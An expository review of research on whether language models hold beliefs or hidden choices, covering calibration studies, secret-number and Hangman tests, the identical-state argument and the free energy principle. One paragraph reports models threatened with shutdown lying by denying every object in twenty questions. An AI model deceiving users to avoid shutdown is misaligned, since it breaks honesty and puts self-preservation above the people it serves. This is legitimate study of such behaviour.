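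These results make it easier to treat the best models' stated numbers as degrees of belief, but a calculator that applied the formula correctly would also pass the test. All seven models were almost perfectly coherent on artificial problems that gave all the numbers and required only a calculation. The models made larger errors on claims with several linked parts, often when they had to form their own estimates from words such as "usually". DeepSeek V4-Pro made persistent errors even when the prompt gave every number. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated probabilities from models' internal activity and found little exact coherence. It treats its figures as estimates of support, not direct observations of a unique set of credences.

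Smolin and Wilder tested whether one number could account for many kinds of answer. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions, including requests for a probability, simple decisions and bets. They estimated a single hidden value from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, this value correctly ranked 80–95% of pairs of cases in which the model's answers differed. Adding a second hidden value did not noticeably improve the predictions.

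In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This is a much better result for stated numbers than Matta and colleagues found, but they tested whether a number separates right answers from wrong ones, while this study tested how well it predicts a model's other answers. Weaker models were also less consistent when the same choice was presented in different forms. They often required a higher probability to say yes to a bet than to an equivalent decision without one. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all of this and still deny that the hidden value is a belief.

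### Stability over repeated answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested whether a model's probabilities form a martingale as it adds its own answers to its context. A martingale is a sequence whose expected future value always equals its present value, like a gambler's savings in a fair game, which go up and down but in no predictable direction. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write a long list of answers to one multiple-choice question, each following the earlier ones, and recorded its probabilities for the next answer at each step.

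The model's own answers are not new evidence about the question, so a coherent believer should not expect them to shift its confidence in any particular direction. It would be odd to be 70% confident in an answer and expect to be 50% confident after repeating it five times. Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models failed this test on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. Kim and colleagues found that on ordinary questions, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift was smaller when the list began with a few answers from independent reruns, and smaller still after extra training that rewarded consistency.

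Kim and colleagues describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, but those probabilities depend on how the list begins. On a set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly. The settled probabilities picked the right answer for 50% of the questions when the list started empty, and for 78% when it started with five independent answers. The probabilities become stable in both cases, so stability alone cannot show which of the two sets, if either, represents the model's credences.

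The martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of coherence, as Kim and colleagues stress. A coin with a fixed 70% chance of heads satisfies it. In their experiments, reducing the drift did not always improve calibration.

### How firmly a model holds a prediction

Evidence from outside should move a belief, and how far it does so depends on what the belief already rests on. Someone who has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 may both put the chance of heads at 0.5. With k heads in n tosses, and no initial reason to favour any rate of heads, the standard estimate is

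(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If the coin lands heads once more, the first person's estimate rises to 0.6 and the second person's to only 0.51. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the estimate the content of a belief and the amount of evidence the belief is worth its weight. The frequency of an answer across reruns could at best reveal a belief's content, not its weight.

They measured weight by showing models some tosses, adding m new ones, and calculating how much the final estimate depended on the old proportion of heads (a) and on the new one (S). The weight is then

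w = m × a / S

For an ideal reasoner who has seen n tosses, the weight w equals n. In nine open models, the weight for 64 tosses was between 20 and 53 when the prompt listed every result. When the prompt gave only the totals, which contain the same information about the coin, the weight ranged from 9 to 151. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the weight was between 58 and 67 for both kinds of prompt.

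Even the content of the measured belief depended on how Li and colleagues asked. After a list of 64 tosses, the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to heads on the next toss followed the proportion of heads fairly well, with a slope of 0.74, where 1 is perfect. But when they asked the three smallest models how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, the slopes were between 0.02 and 0.32. Hofweber and colleagues say that a stronger credence should be harder to give up when new evidence comes in. The probability of a yes can't guarantee this, because two states that produce the same answer now may respond very differently to the same evidence.

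### Whether models can describe their own answers

If a model's answer frequencies were its degrees of belief and it could report those beliefs, it should be able to say how often it would give each answer. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested this with a method called SelfReflect. They sampled 50 answers to a question from a model and asked it to summarise, in one reply, all the answers it might give and how likely each was. A second model then filled in missing words in further answers, using either the summary or the 50 samples as a guide. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, both should lead to the same guesses.

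Across 16 models, asking a model to summarize the distribution of its answers was not consistently better than giving the single most likely answer, even when the model was asked to reason about the possibilities first. Four reasoning models did no better. Summaries were more faithful when the model could first read 10 or 20 of its own sampled answers, so it could describe the distribution when it was shown samples from it.

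Qwen2.5 72B, which Kirchhof and colleagues examined more closely, often listed alternatives that it would hardly ever give. On 36% of questions, its reasoned summary mentioned several possible answers although the samples all agreed. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A model might also be unsure between Paris and Marseille and still answer Paris in every run. Its summary would then describe its credence fairly well, even though it described its answers poorly.

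## Testing for a hidden choice by rerunning a conversation

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly chooses the object at the start and keeps it in mind. A language model in the same role will usually reply that it has thought of something, but the object does not appear in the conversation, so the reply is a claim about an internal state. The system either has settled on an object or has not, whereas a credence comes in degrees.

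Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a way to check the claim using a feature of many chat programs that regenerates the latest reply. The human player gives up and asks what the object was, and the model names something that fits all its earlier answers. The player then regenerates that reply, and sometimes the model names a different object that also fits.

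Suppose the earlier answers established that the object is a fruit, usually red and smaller than a fist. The model first names a cherry, then a strawberry when the player regenerates the reply. The preceding conversation is the same in both cases. If the model had settled on a cherry before the question and reported its choice accurately, it would have named a cherry both times. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that it made up an object when asked rather than choosing one at the start.

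The player has to regenerate the last reply rather than start a new game, because a person might also pick a different object in each game. Getting the same object every time would not show that the model had chosen it earlier. At temperature zero, a model gives practically the same reply whenever it receives the same text, so it would name the same object every time even if it had not chosen one before being asked to name it.

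Shanahan and colleagues compare the model's position during the game to a superposition, in which every object that fits the answers so far remains possible and each new answer rules some out. They use this comparison to describe the model's behaviour and do not say whether the network represents any of those objects.

### The sum test

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, devised a numerical version of the test. They ask a model to think of a whole number from 1 to n without revealing it. After an acknowledgement that the model has done so, they ask whether the number is i, and the model must answer yes or no. They ask about only one number per conversation and use the answers from many conversations to estimate the probability of a yes for each number.

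Suppose that the system really does fix one number, X, before the question. Suppose also that

- it is honest and accurate, so it says yes if X is the number in the question and no otherwise;
- its choice does not depend on which number the question will name.

The probability of a yes to "is it i?" is then simply the probability that the system chose i:

P(yes | asked about i) = P(X = i | asked about i) = P(X = i)

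The first step uses honesty and the second uses independence. The system always chooses exactly one number, so the probabilities P(X = 1), P(X = 2) and so on up to P(X = n) add up to 1. The yes-probabilities must therefore also add up to 1. This is true even if the system chooses some numbers more often than others, such as 7 in 60% of conversations and the remaining numbers in the other 40%.

Huang and colleagues tested 17 models, with versions dating from May 2024 to April 2025. They used the numbers 1 to 10 and ran 200 conversations for each number, or 2,000 per model. The paper prints an impossible negative sum for one model, o1-mini. The other 16 had these sums:

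| Sum of the ten yes-rates | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o (May and November 2024), GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, DeepSeek-V3 |
| 0.005 to 0.045 | QwQ-32B, o4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B |
| 0.205 to 0.640 | o3-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 |
| 0.980 to 1.195 | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o (August 2024), Llama 3.1 405B |

With 200 conversations per number, a sum near 1 has a standard error of at most about 0.07. The sums for Llama 3.1 8B (0.980) and the August version of GPT-4o (1.085) are therefore close enough to 1 to pass. The sum for Llama 3.1 405B (1.195) is probably too high.

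GPT-4o's pass looks like a coincidence, because its sum depended heavily on the range of numbers. The sum was 0 for 1 to 2, 2.18 for 1 to 3, 1.6 for 1 to 5 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. With ten numbers, the model said yes to 7 in 60.5% of conversations, to 6 in 20%, and never to 1 or 2. Many of the other models also favoured 7, which people often choose when asked to name a number.

### What passing and failing establish

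A system with no hidden number can easily pass the sum test. Suppose it ignores everything before the question and says yes one time in ten, whatever number the question names. Its ten yes-probabilities are each 0.1 and add up to 1, so the test cannot distinguish it from a system that picks a number at random and answers honestly.

If the player asks about all ten numbers in one conversation, an honest system with a fixed number says yes exactly once. A system that answers at random, with a 10% chance of yes on each question, says yes exactly once in only 39% of games. It never says yes in 35% and says yes more than once in 26%, so this longer game would often detect it.

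But a system can pass even the longer game without choosing a number in advance, if it takes its earlier answers into account. It could say yes to the first question with probability 1/10. If it says no, it says yes to the second with probability 1/9, then 1/8, and so on, until it must say yes to the last remaining number. After a yes, it says no to every later question. It will say yes exactly once, and is equally likely to do so at any of the ten questions, just as if it had picked a number at random beforehand.

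Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, simulated this strategy in the code-breaking game Bulls and Cows. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but in the wrong place. One simulated host fixed a number at the start. Another fixed no number and scored each guess against a random number that fitted all its earlier answers. The guesser needed an average of 5.92 guesses against either host.

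Failing the sum test is also ambiguous, because it shows only that at least one of the assumptions is false. Suppose a system does hold a number but sometimes answers wrongly. It says yes to its own number with probability a and to any other number with probability b. The sum of its yes-probabilities is

a + (n − 1)b

With ten numbers, a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, the sum is 1.35, higher than any of the models' sums for ten numbers. The sum is 0 for a system that holds a number and always denies it, the same as for seven of the models.

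A model could realistically answer dishonestly. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models play twenty questions and write the object they had selected in a separate field of every reply, which ensured that a choice existed. They then made several copies of the conversation and asked each copy about a different object. When the models were threatened with shutdown if they lost, Qwen3 235B denied every remaining object in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%. GPT-4o never did, and without the threat the other two did so in at most 1.3% of games.

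Some failures are harder to explain by wrong answers. When GPT-4o played with three numbers, its rates of saying yes to each number added up to 2.18. Even if it always said yes to its hidden number, it would have to say yes to each of the other two 59% of the time on average. A hidden number with so little influence on the answers would hardly explain them.

The independence assumption fails if the system settles on a number only after reading the question. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models do something like this and judge how plausible a guess is. A guess among ten numbers is right one time in ten, so the most likely answer is no. That could explain the many sums near 0, but not the sum of 2.18.

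### Why runs with the same text share a state

The way a standard language model works gives a more direct reason to doubt that it has made a hidden choice. If one run has secretly chosen 3 and another has chosen 7, the two runs differ internally. A run-specific state is an internal difference like this between two runs of the same system.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that two runs cannot differ in this way while their text is the same:

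1. The weights are the same in every run.
2. The network computes its internal state from the weights and the text so far, with no other input.
3. Random draws happen only after the network has computed the probabilities for the next token, and a draw affects later steps only through the token it adds to the text.
4. Two runs with identical text so far are therefore in identical states and assign the same probabilities to everything that could follow.
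5. If one run later says 3 and the other says 7, the difference arose in a draw after that point. It cannot reveal that the runs had already made different choices.

In Shkolnikov's example, a user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". The experimenter keeps the temperature at zero until the final question, which asks for the number, and raises it only for that reply. All the runs then have the same text and the same state up to that question, but the answers may range over all ten numbers.

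Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, had earlier expressed the same idea mathematically. If X₁ to X_t are the tokens so far, the model's state is a function of them:

State_t = f(X₁, …, X_t)

Let Y_t be the model's next output. Then

I(State_t; Y_t | X₁, …, X_t) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much more someone who knows the text would learn about the output by also knowing the state. It is zero because the text determines the state. Servers store intermediate results to save time, but the text and the weights determine those results too, as Kocakir and Ugurdag point out. Rounding can make two states differ slightly, as in the temperature-zero experiment with Richard Feynman's birthplace, but the differences there came from the server's workload.

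Computers produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Fixing the seed in advance fixes the whole conversation, so one could object that the choice is already made. Jahrens and Martinetz reply that such a choice is not stable. In a game of rock, paper, scissors, changing the last question from "what did you choose?" to "what is your choice?" may change the answer even with the same seed. A person who had chosen rock would say rock to either question.

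The argument applies only while the texts are identical. If one run acknowledges the request with "Ready!" and another with "I've picked one", their states differ, and their later answers may differ for that reason. A model could in principle encode its choice in its wording. Experimenters can prevent this by writing the acknowledgement themselves, so that it is the same in every run.

### When the conversation contains a choice

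Shkolnikov tested what Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B report when they have made no choice and when the text contains one. Each model received a list of ten options, numbered 0 to 9, and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The testing program wrote the "DONE" itself. It also saved the model's state and restored it before each question, so that no answer could influence another.

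When asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. In a second version, the instructions included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models assigned option 8 a probability of about 99.9%. Each option also had a two-digit value, and when asked for that value instead of the option's number, both models gave the right one in all 160 cases.

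In a third version, the program selected the model's choice by a random draw and added it to the conversation. After that, the model's preferred answer matched the recorded choice in about 99% of the copies. The same models therefore reported a choice reliably once it was in their text, so the spread of answers in the first version was not because they were generally unable to answer such questions. The experiment does not show that a model can remember a choice it has never written down, because in the second and third versions the model could read the choice in the conversation.

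These results bear on a disagreement about how to interpret changing answers. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly select one of ten numbers or objects and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the copy which item the model had selected. They set the temperature to zero where they could, so that randomness would not explain any changes in the answers.

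GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects, and most models changed their answers at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues treat the answer as a measure of the model's internal belief and conclude that its hidden goal drifts during the game.

Shkolnikov objects that asking about the selection adds new text and so produces a new state. The reply shows which answer is most likely after the question, but the model may not have chosen that answer earlier. Each turn of the game also adds text, so the most likely answer can change even if there was no earlier belief to change. In Shkolnikov's experiment, repeated questions produced similar drift when no choice had been established, and almost none when the text contained one.

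Both sides agree that models stay consistent when the choice is in the text. They disagree about whether the changing answers reflect a belief that drifts or the lack of any belief. The answers alone fit either explanation. The identical-state argument excludes only choices that differ between runs with the same text, so every copy could still share a belief that changes as the text grows.

### Newer systems playing Hangman and number games

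Two newer studies used longer games instead of the sum test. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had models choose the secret word in Hangman, or a secret illness for a medical student to diagnose. After four turns, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. They told one copy to reveal the secret and asked the others about that secret and four alternatives, all five meant to fit all the earlier answers. To pass, the model had to say yes to the revealed secret and no to the alternatives.

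They tested two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, with 50 games for each combination of model, game and type of memory:

| What the model could read at each turn | Passed in Hangman | Passed in the diagnosis game |
|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and all its earlier hidden reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| The conversation and short private notes, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

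The ranges cover the four models. Access to reasoning or notes made a very large difference in Hangman. The diagnosis game shows again that a failure does not prove there was no secret. Qwen3 32B passed only 16% of these games with its earlier reasoning available and 18% with notes, probably in part because it often wrote the illness into the visible conversation, which counted as a failure.

Baldelli and colleagues also prove a theorem about models whose only input is the visible conversation. Suppose the board in Hangman shows _ A _ and the word could still be "cat" or "ham". If the player guesses C, the right answer is yes for "cat" and no for "ham". The conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's probability of saying yes is also the same. The model therefore cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly for whichever word it is supposed to have chosen.

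The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. A model that used "cat" in every game could answer consistently while reading only the visible text, and the player still could not work out the word until enough letters had appeared. The theorem therefore rules out reliably keeping a secret that varies between runs, but not one that every copy shares.

Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT Voice, a recent commercial product, on 26 November 2026. Each time, it said it had picked a number. There are 27,216 possible numbers, so a program could check after every answer which ones still fit. In all five games, its answers had ruled out every number by some point between the fourth and seventh turns.

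In one game, the first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. The player guessed it, and ChatGPT replied that only two digits were correct. In four of the five games, ChatGPT named a number when the player gave up and asked for it. Each number contradicted at least four of the answers ChatGPT had given in that game. In the fifth game, ChatGPT said it had forgotten the number.

Contradictions alone are weak evidence that there was no number, since a player who has chosen a number can still score guesses wrongly. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions about the size, weight and other properties of a secret object, and it contradicted itself within 250 questions in 173 of 200 games. When they told it the object at every step, it still did so in 158 games. The ChatGPT games are stronger evidence because the numbers ChatGPT named at the end matched so few of its answers,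 but five games from one account are a small sample.

### Where a run could keep a secret

The identical-state argument requires both runs to have read the same text, including any text the user can't see. Many models write hidden reasoning before they reply. If a model writes "I'll pick GALAXY" in its reasoning, it has made a choice specific to that run, and another run with the same visible reply may have picked JUNGLE. Someone who sees only the replies can't tell whether the two runs are in the same state.

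The choice lasts only as long as the system keeps the reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues saw this when they played Hangman with Gemini 3 in November 2025. According to the summary of its reasoning, Gemini chose "GALAXY" as its secret word in the first turn. When they asked in the second turn whether the word contained an A, it reasoned from a different secret word, "JUNGLE", and answered no.

Kocakir and Ugurdag report that many systems discard their hidden reasoning after each turn, that OpenAI lets developers carry it forward, and that newer Claude models keep it by default. When a system keeps its reasoning, rerunning a conversation tests for a hidden choice only if the copies also receive that reasoning. Otherwise, the answers may differ because the copying removed the choice.

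Outside memory has the same effect. A program that stores notes and gives them to the model at each turn can hold a secret that never appears in the visible conversation, but only if something writes the secret in the notes. Baldelli and colleagues tested four existing memory systems, which collect information from the visible conversation. Models using them passed at most 14% of the Hangman games, because nobody had stated the secret word in the conversation.

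Some experimental models also carry forward an internal state that is not text. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes one such design, including a version in which this state varies randomly. Two runs of that version could have identical text but different internal states, so step 2 of the identical-state argument would fail.

The argument shows that runs with the same text cannot have made different choices, but every copy might still favour the same answer. When Baldelli and colleagues asked models to reveal their secret words in Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B most often named "planet" and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B most often named "python".

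A model can also lean toward an answer before the text shows it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that a model's probabilities for the possible final answers tend to settle before the answer appears. The text so far determines these probabilities, so every exact copy made at that point has the same leaning.

If every copy answers 7, the model may have settled on 7 when it was asked to think of a number, or it may have made up 7 only when asked what the number was. No number of reruns can distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same answers. Researchers would have to find a leaning toward 7 in the network's activity before the model is asked for the number, then change that activity to see whether the answer changes too.

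### Storing the secret outside the model

There are several ways to give a model a secret that lasts. Shanahan and colleagues suggest a hidden monologue that records the object, or a coded note in the visible conversation. Jahrens and Martinetz propose adding a random vector (a list of random numbers) to the model's input at the start of each conversation, and training the model to make the same unstated choice whenever it receives the same vector. Two runs with identical visible text would have different vectors and could hold different choices.

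A hidden note lets the host answer consistently, but the player still has to trust that the note exists and that nobody has changed it. A host could keep changing the secret to prolong the game. In simulations by Kocakir and Ugurdag, a host that always chose the answer ruling out the fewest numbers never contradicted itself, but the guesser needed an average of 8.37 guesses instead of 5.92.

The proposed solution keeps the number outside the model and lets the player check it afterwards. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from a piece of data. In practice, nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint.

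1. Before the first guess, a server picks a random number and a long random string, called a salt. It stores both where the model cannot read them.
2. The server computes a hash of the salt and the number together, and the model tells the player the hash. The salt is necessary because a player could otherwise compute the hashes of all 27,216 possible numbers and see which one matched.
3. After each guess, a program on the server compares it with the stored number and works out the score. The model only passes the score on.
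4. At the end, the server reveals the number and the salt. The player's device recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the one from the start.

If the hashes match, the player knows the number stayed the same throughout the game. This is a fact about the server's record, not the model's internal state, because the model did not have the number until the server revealed it.

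## Ensemble averages and the state of a single member

Suppose that a machine has one internal switch, which points to +1 or −1 with equal probability. An ensemble average is the mean of a quantity over many copies or possible histories of a system. For this switch it is

½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0

Adding copies makes the average more precise but doesn't make it a better description of any single copy. The mean of 100 independent switches is typically within about 0.1 of zero, and the mean of 10,000 within about 0.01, but each switch still points to +1 or −1, never 0. Similarly, Mr Brown's true score was 0.7, a score that no single answer could have.

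How well an average describes one copy depends on how much the copies differ. The switch has a standard deviation of 1, and the average differs from every copy's state by 1. If the copies' states were clustered around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the average would be within 0.03 of nearly all of them. The average alone does not distinguish these cases, so applying it to a single copy also requires knowing the spread.

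An average can also describe a copy's history without describing its present state. If each switch flips at random many times a second, one switch's average position over an hour will be close to 0 as well. If the switches never flip, each one's average over time is +1 or −1. Physicists call a system ergodic when its long-run average matches the ensemble average. Even in an ergodic system, the average does not determine which way a switch is pointing now.

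### Beliefs and boundaries in the free energy principle

The free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, uses averages to attribute beliefs to physical systems. It began as an account of the brain, and its supporters now apply it to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings. According to Millidge, Seth and Buckley's *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), the principle's central claim is that we can interpret the internal dynamics of such a system as performing, on average, a simple kind of Bayesian inference about its environment. Bayesian inference means revising probabilities based on evidence.

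The theory divides the world into internal states (μ), external states (η) and the boundary or "blanket" states (b) between them. For a person looking at a scene, the internal states might be activity in the visual cortex, the external states the objects in view, and the boundary states the activity of the retina and the position of the eyes. The boundary has to satisfy a condition called a Markov blanket: for anyone who already knows the boundary state, learning the internal state adds no information about the external state. In symbols,

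p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, work out the case in which all the states vary around zero and follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. The expected internal state, given the boundary, is then

E[μ | b] = Σ_μb Σ_b⁻¹ b

Here Σ_μb contains the covariances between internal and boundary states, and Σ_b contains the variances and covariances of the boundary states. With one variable of each kind, the formula reduces to the covariance of μ and b, divided by the variance of b, times b, which is the ordinary regression line for predicting μ from b. Replacing μ with η gives the expected external state.

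One of their numerical examples has one internal, one boundary and one external variable. The boundary state has variance 1 and a covariance of −0.5 with each of the other two. Given a boundary state b, the expected internal and external states are therefore both −0.5b. If b is 2, both are −1.

Since both expected values depend on the boundary, a rule can match each expected internal state with an expected external state. Da Costa and colleagues call this rule a synchronisation map. It exists as long as any two boundary states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. They associate every internal state with a "belief", meaning a probability distribution over external states centred on the value that the map gives. In the example, an internal state of −1 encodes the belief that the external state is around −1, with a variance of 0.5. This is the true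 distribution of external states when the boundary state is 2.

The belief is exactly right only if the internal state equals its expected value, which it usually doesn't in a single copy. Among copies with a boundary state of 2, the internal state has an expected value of −1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. Only about 11% of these copies have an internal state within 0.1 of −1. About 8% have an internal state above zero, and so encode the belief that the external state is probably positive when it is probably negative.

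### The most likely state and the actual state

Friston's 2013 version of the theory attached beliefs to the actual internal state. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, divide the argument for it into six steps:

1. Describe the system's motion in terms of its steady-state distribution, which gives the long-run probability of finding it in each state.
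2. Simplify the description of the internal states, and of the boundary states through which the system acts, so that the motion of each depends only on how the probability changes with that same kind of state.
3. Assert that each internal state has an associated belief, and that the motion follows the slope of a quantity called variational free energy. This quantity has two parts: how improbable the system's current state is, and how far the belief is from the correct distribution over external states.
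4. Infer that the gap between the belief and the correct distribution does not change when the internal or active states change slightly.
5. Infer that the gap is zero, so the belief is correct.
6. Conclude that the internal states appear to have solved a problem of Bayesian inference.

Biehl and colleagues gave counterexamples to steps 2, 3 and 5. Step 2 leaves out couplings that some systems have. For step 3, they found systems that meet the stated conditions but for which no suitable belief exists. Step 5 fails because a constant gap need not be zero, and they constructed examples in which the gap is constant and as large as one likes.

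Newer versions attach the belief to a different state. According to Friston's monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), every boundary state must have a most likely internal state, and the belief belongs to that internal state. In the Gaussian case, the most likely state is the same as the expected state. Biehl and colleagues accept that their technical objections do not apply to this version, but they question its interpretation. The most likely internal state depends only on the boundary state, so someone who knew the boundary state and the formula could calculate it without looking inside the system. It is therefore unclear why we should say the internal states, rather than the boundary states, encode the belief.

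In the Gaussian example, the external state has a variance of 0.75. Predicting it from the boundary state reduces the variance to 0.5. The expected internal state predicts it equally well, because it is the boundary state multiplied by −0.5. The actual internal state reduces the variance only to about 0.67. A single copy's internal state therefore carries some information about the external state, but less than the average that replaces it in the theory.

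The most likely state can be an even worse guide when the distribution is not Gaussian. Suppose that, for some boundary state, the switch points to +1 in 51% of copies and −1 in 49%. The most likely state is +1, but nearly half the copies are in the opposite state. Biehl and colleagues point out that a system need not spend most of its time near its most likely state unless the distribution has a single, fairly sharp peak.

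Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) answered an earlier version of this critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They agreed that some of the observations were correct but denied that any of them refuted the principle. They said the principle applies only when the boundary arises from a particular sparse pattern of influences, which early papers had not made explicit. They called the possible gap between belief and correct distribution "unremarkable", since inference can be approximate as well as exact. Their summary of the theory also assigns the beliefs to the expected internal state for each boundary state. That avoids the counterexamples, but it leaves open what the argument implies about a copy whose internal state differs from the expected one.

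### Average flow and the path of one system

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) argue in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* that the theory confuses two quantities that describe change over time: the average flow, which is the average rate of change among all copies that now have a given boundary state, and the rate at which the average itself changes as the boundary state changes. The theory connects free energy to the average flow, then draws conclusions about how the system's most likely states move.

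Their simplest example has one boundary state b and one other state y:

dy/dt = −y + 1.2b + noise

db/dt = −y − b + noise

Left alone, the system keeps returning towards y = 0 and b = 0. In the long run, the average value of y among copies with boundary state b is about 0.048b. Now consider the copies that have b = 1 at some moment:

1. Their average y is 0.048.
2. Their average flow in y is −0.048 + 1.2, or about +1.15. This suggests that y is moving quickly away from zero.
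3. Their average flow in b is −0.048 − 1, or about −1.05, so their boundary states are falling.
4. The average y for a given boundary state is 0.048b. As b falls at a rate of 1.05, this average falls too, at a rate of about 0.05.

The average flow is positive, while the average itself is moving towards zero. Without noise, a copy that started at these values would spiral inwards, with y rising to about 0.4 and then returning almost to zero within three units of time. The average flow describes only the start of this path. It is an average over the copies that have b = 1 at the moment, and a copy leaves that group as soon as its boundary state changes. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that predicting what a system will do next requires its history, which the average flow leaves out.

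They found the same mismatch in larger linear systems with weak connections. Under the conditions the theory requires, the average flow was about zero even though the most likely states kept moving. They also found that these conditions hold only in a narrow class of systems, in which the system and its environment influence each other symmetrically. That seems a poor fit for living things, which often affect their surroundings differently from how their surroundings affect them. Their calculations cover linear systems with weak connections, so they do not rule out a better fit in some strongly connected or nonlinear systems.

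Defenders can reply that the theory was meant to hold only on average. Aguilera and colleagues quote Friston, Da Costa and Parr, who say that the inference emerges "only in expectation", as when neuroscientists average many responses to the same stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues accept that this is a weaker claim but think it is little help in understanding individuals. A population of animals might, on average, act in ways that maximise the number of genes it passes on, but that average would be a poor guide to what one animal will do next, since its behaviour depends on its own history.

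In a later version of the theory, Da Costa's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), proposes that the boundary should separate whole paths through time rather than momentary states. The theory then describes a system's most likely path, and Da Costa derives that this path minimises free energy. A noisy system may follow a different path, but random fluctuations become very small in sufficiently large systems, as they do in the classical mechanics of everyday objects. An individual system's path should then stay close to the most likely one, so a description of the most likely path would also describe the individual. Researchers would have to measure whether a particular brain or cell meets this condition.

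### Systems that behave as if they held beliefs

Other defenders make a weaker claim about belief itself. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022, revised June 2025), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston say that the theory describes a system as if it were performing inference, whether or not it literally is. They suggest that "estimator" might be a better word than "belief", which has too many associations in philosophy. In their sense, anything connected to something else holds a model of it, because its states reflect the statistics of the other thing. They call this sense "very trivial" and mention in a footnote that others have defended more literal readings.

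This reading does not require any copy to contain the belief, so it avoids the objection that most copies are not in the average state. For the same reason, it cannot be used to find out what one copy believes. Similarly, an insurance company can set its prices correctly by treating each customer as having 0.3 accidents a year, without assuming that the figure describes anything inside an individual customer.

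There may also be more than one as-if description of the same system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) considers every set of beliefs that would fit a system's behaviour, including beliefs that the system is in a very different environment from its real one. It contrasts this approach with the free energy principle, whose supporters tend to look for a single privileged belief state tied to the actual environment. If several sets of beliefs fit equally well, "what the system believes" is not well defined without a rule for choosing among them.

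### Averaging inside one system

An average can be part of a system's state when the units being averaged are parts of that system and something in the system reads their mean. Suppose a machine contains 100 sensors. Each outputs the true signal plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a later component averages the outputs. As with parallel tests, averaging divides the variance of the noise by the number of units, here 100, so the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.1.

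If the signal is 0.3, a single sensor's output is positive only 62% of the time, while the mean is positive 99.9% of the time. A machine that has to decide whether the signal is positive will therefore be right far more often if it uses the mean, even though averaging doesn't make any of its sensors more accurate.

On a particular occasion, the mean of the 100 outputs might be 0.27. That value is a fact about the machine's state at the time, and the later component will respond to it. Over many occasions, the mean will average 0.3, but this is an ensemble average, which the machine does not have access to.

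Brains seem to combine noisy signals in a similar way, but the noise in different neurons is not independent. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) measured this in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*. They wanted to explain why monkeys judged the direction of moving dots little better than one could by reading a single well-chosen neuron, when pooling many neurons with independent noise should have made the monkeys much more accurate. They showed the same stimulus repeatedly while recording pairs of neurons simultaneously in a region of the visual cortex that responds to motion. Each neuron's number of electrical pulses varied between presentations, and the correlation of these variations between paired neurons averaged 0.12.

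Even that small correlation greatly reduces the benefit of averaging. By the formula for effective sample size, averaging 100 such neurons reduces noise about as much as averaging 8 independent ones. The table gives the standard deviation of the mean when each unit's noise has a standard deviation of 1 and every pair of units has the same correlation.

| Units averaged | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.12 |
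|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

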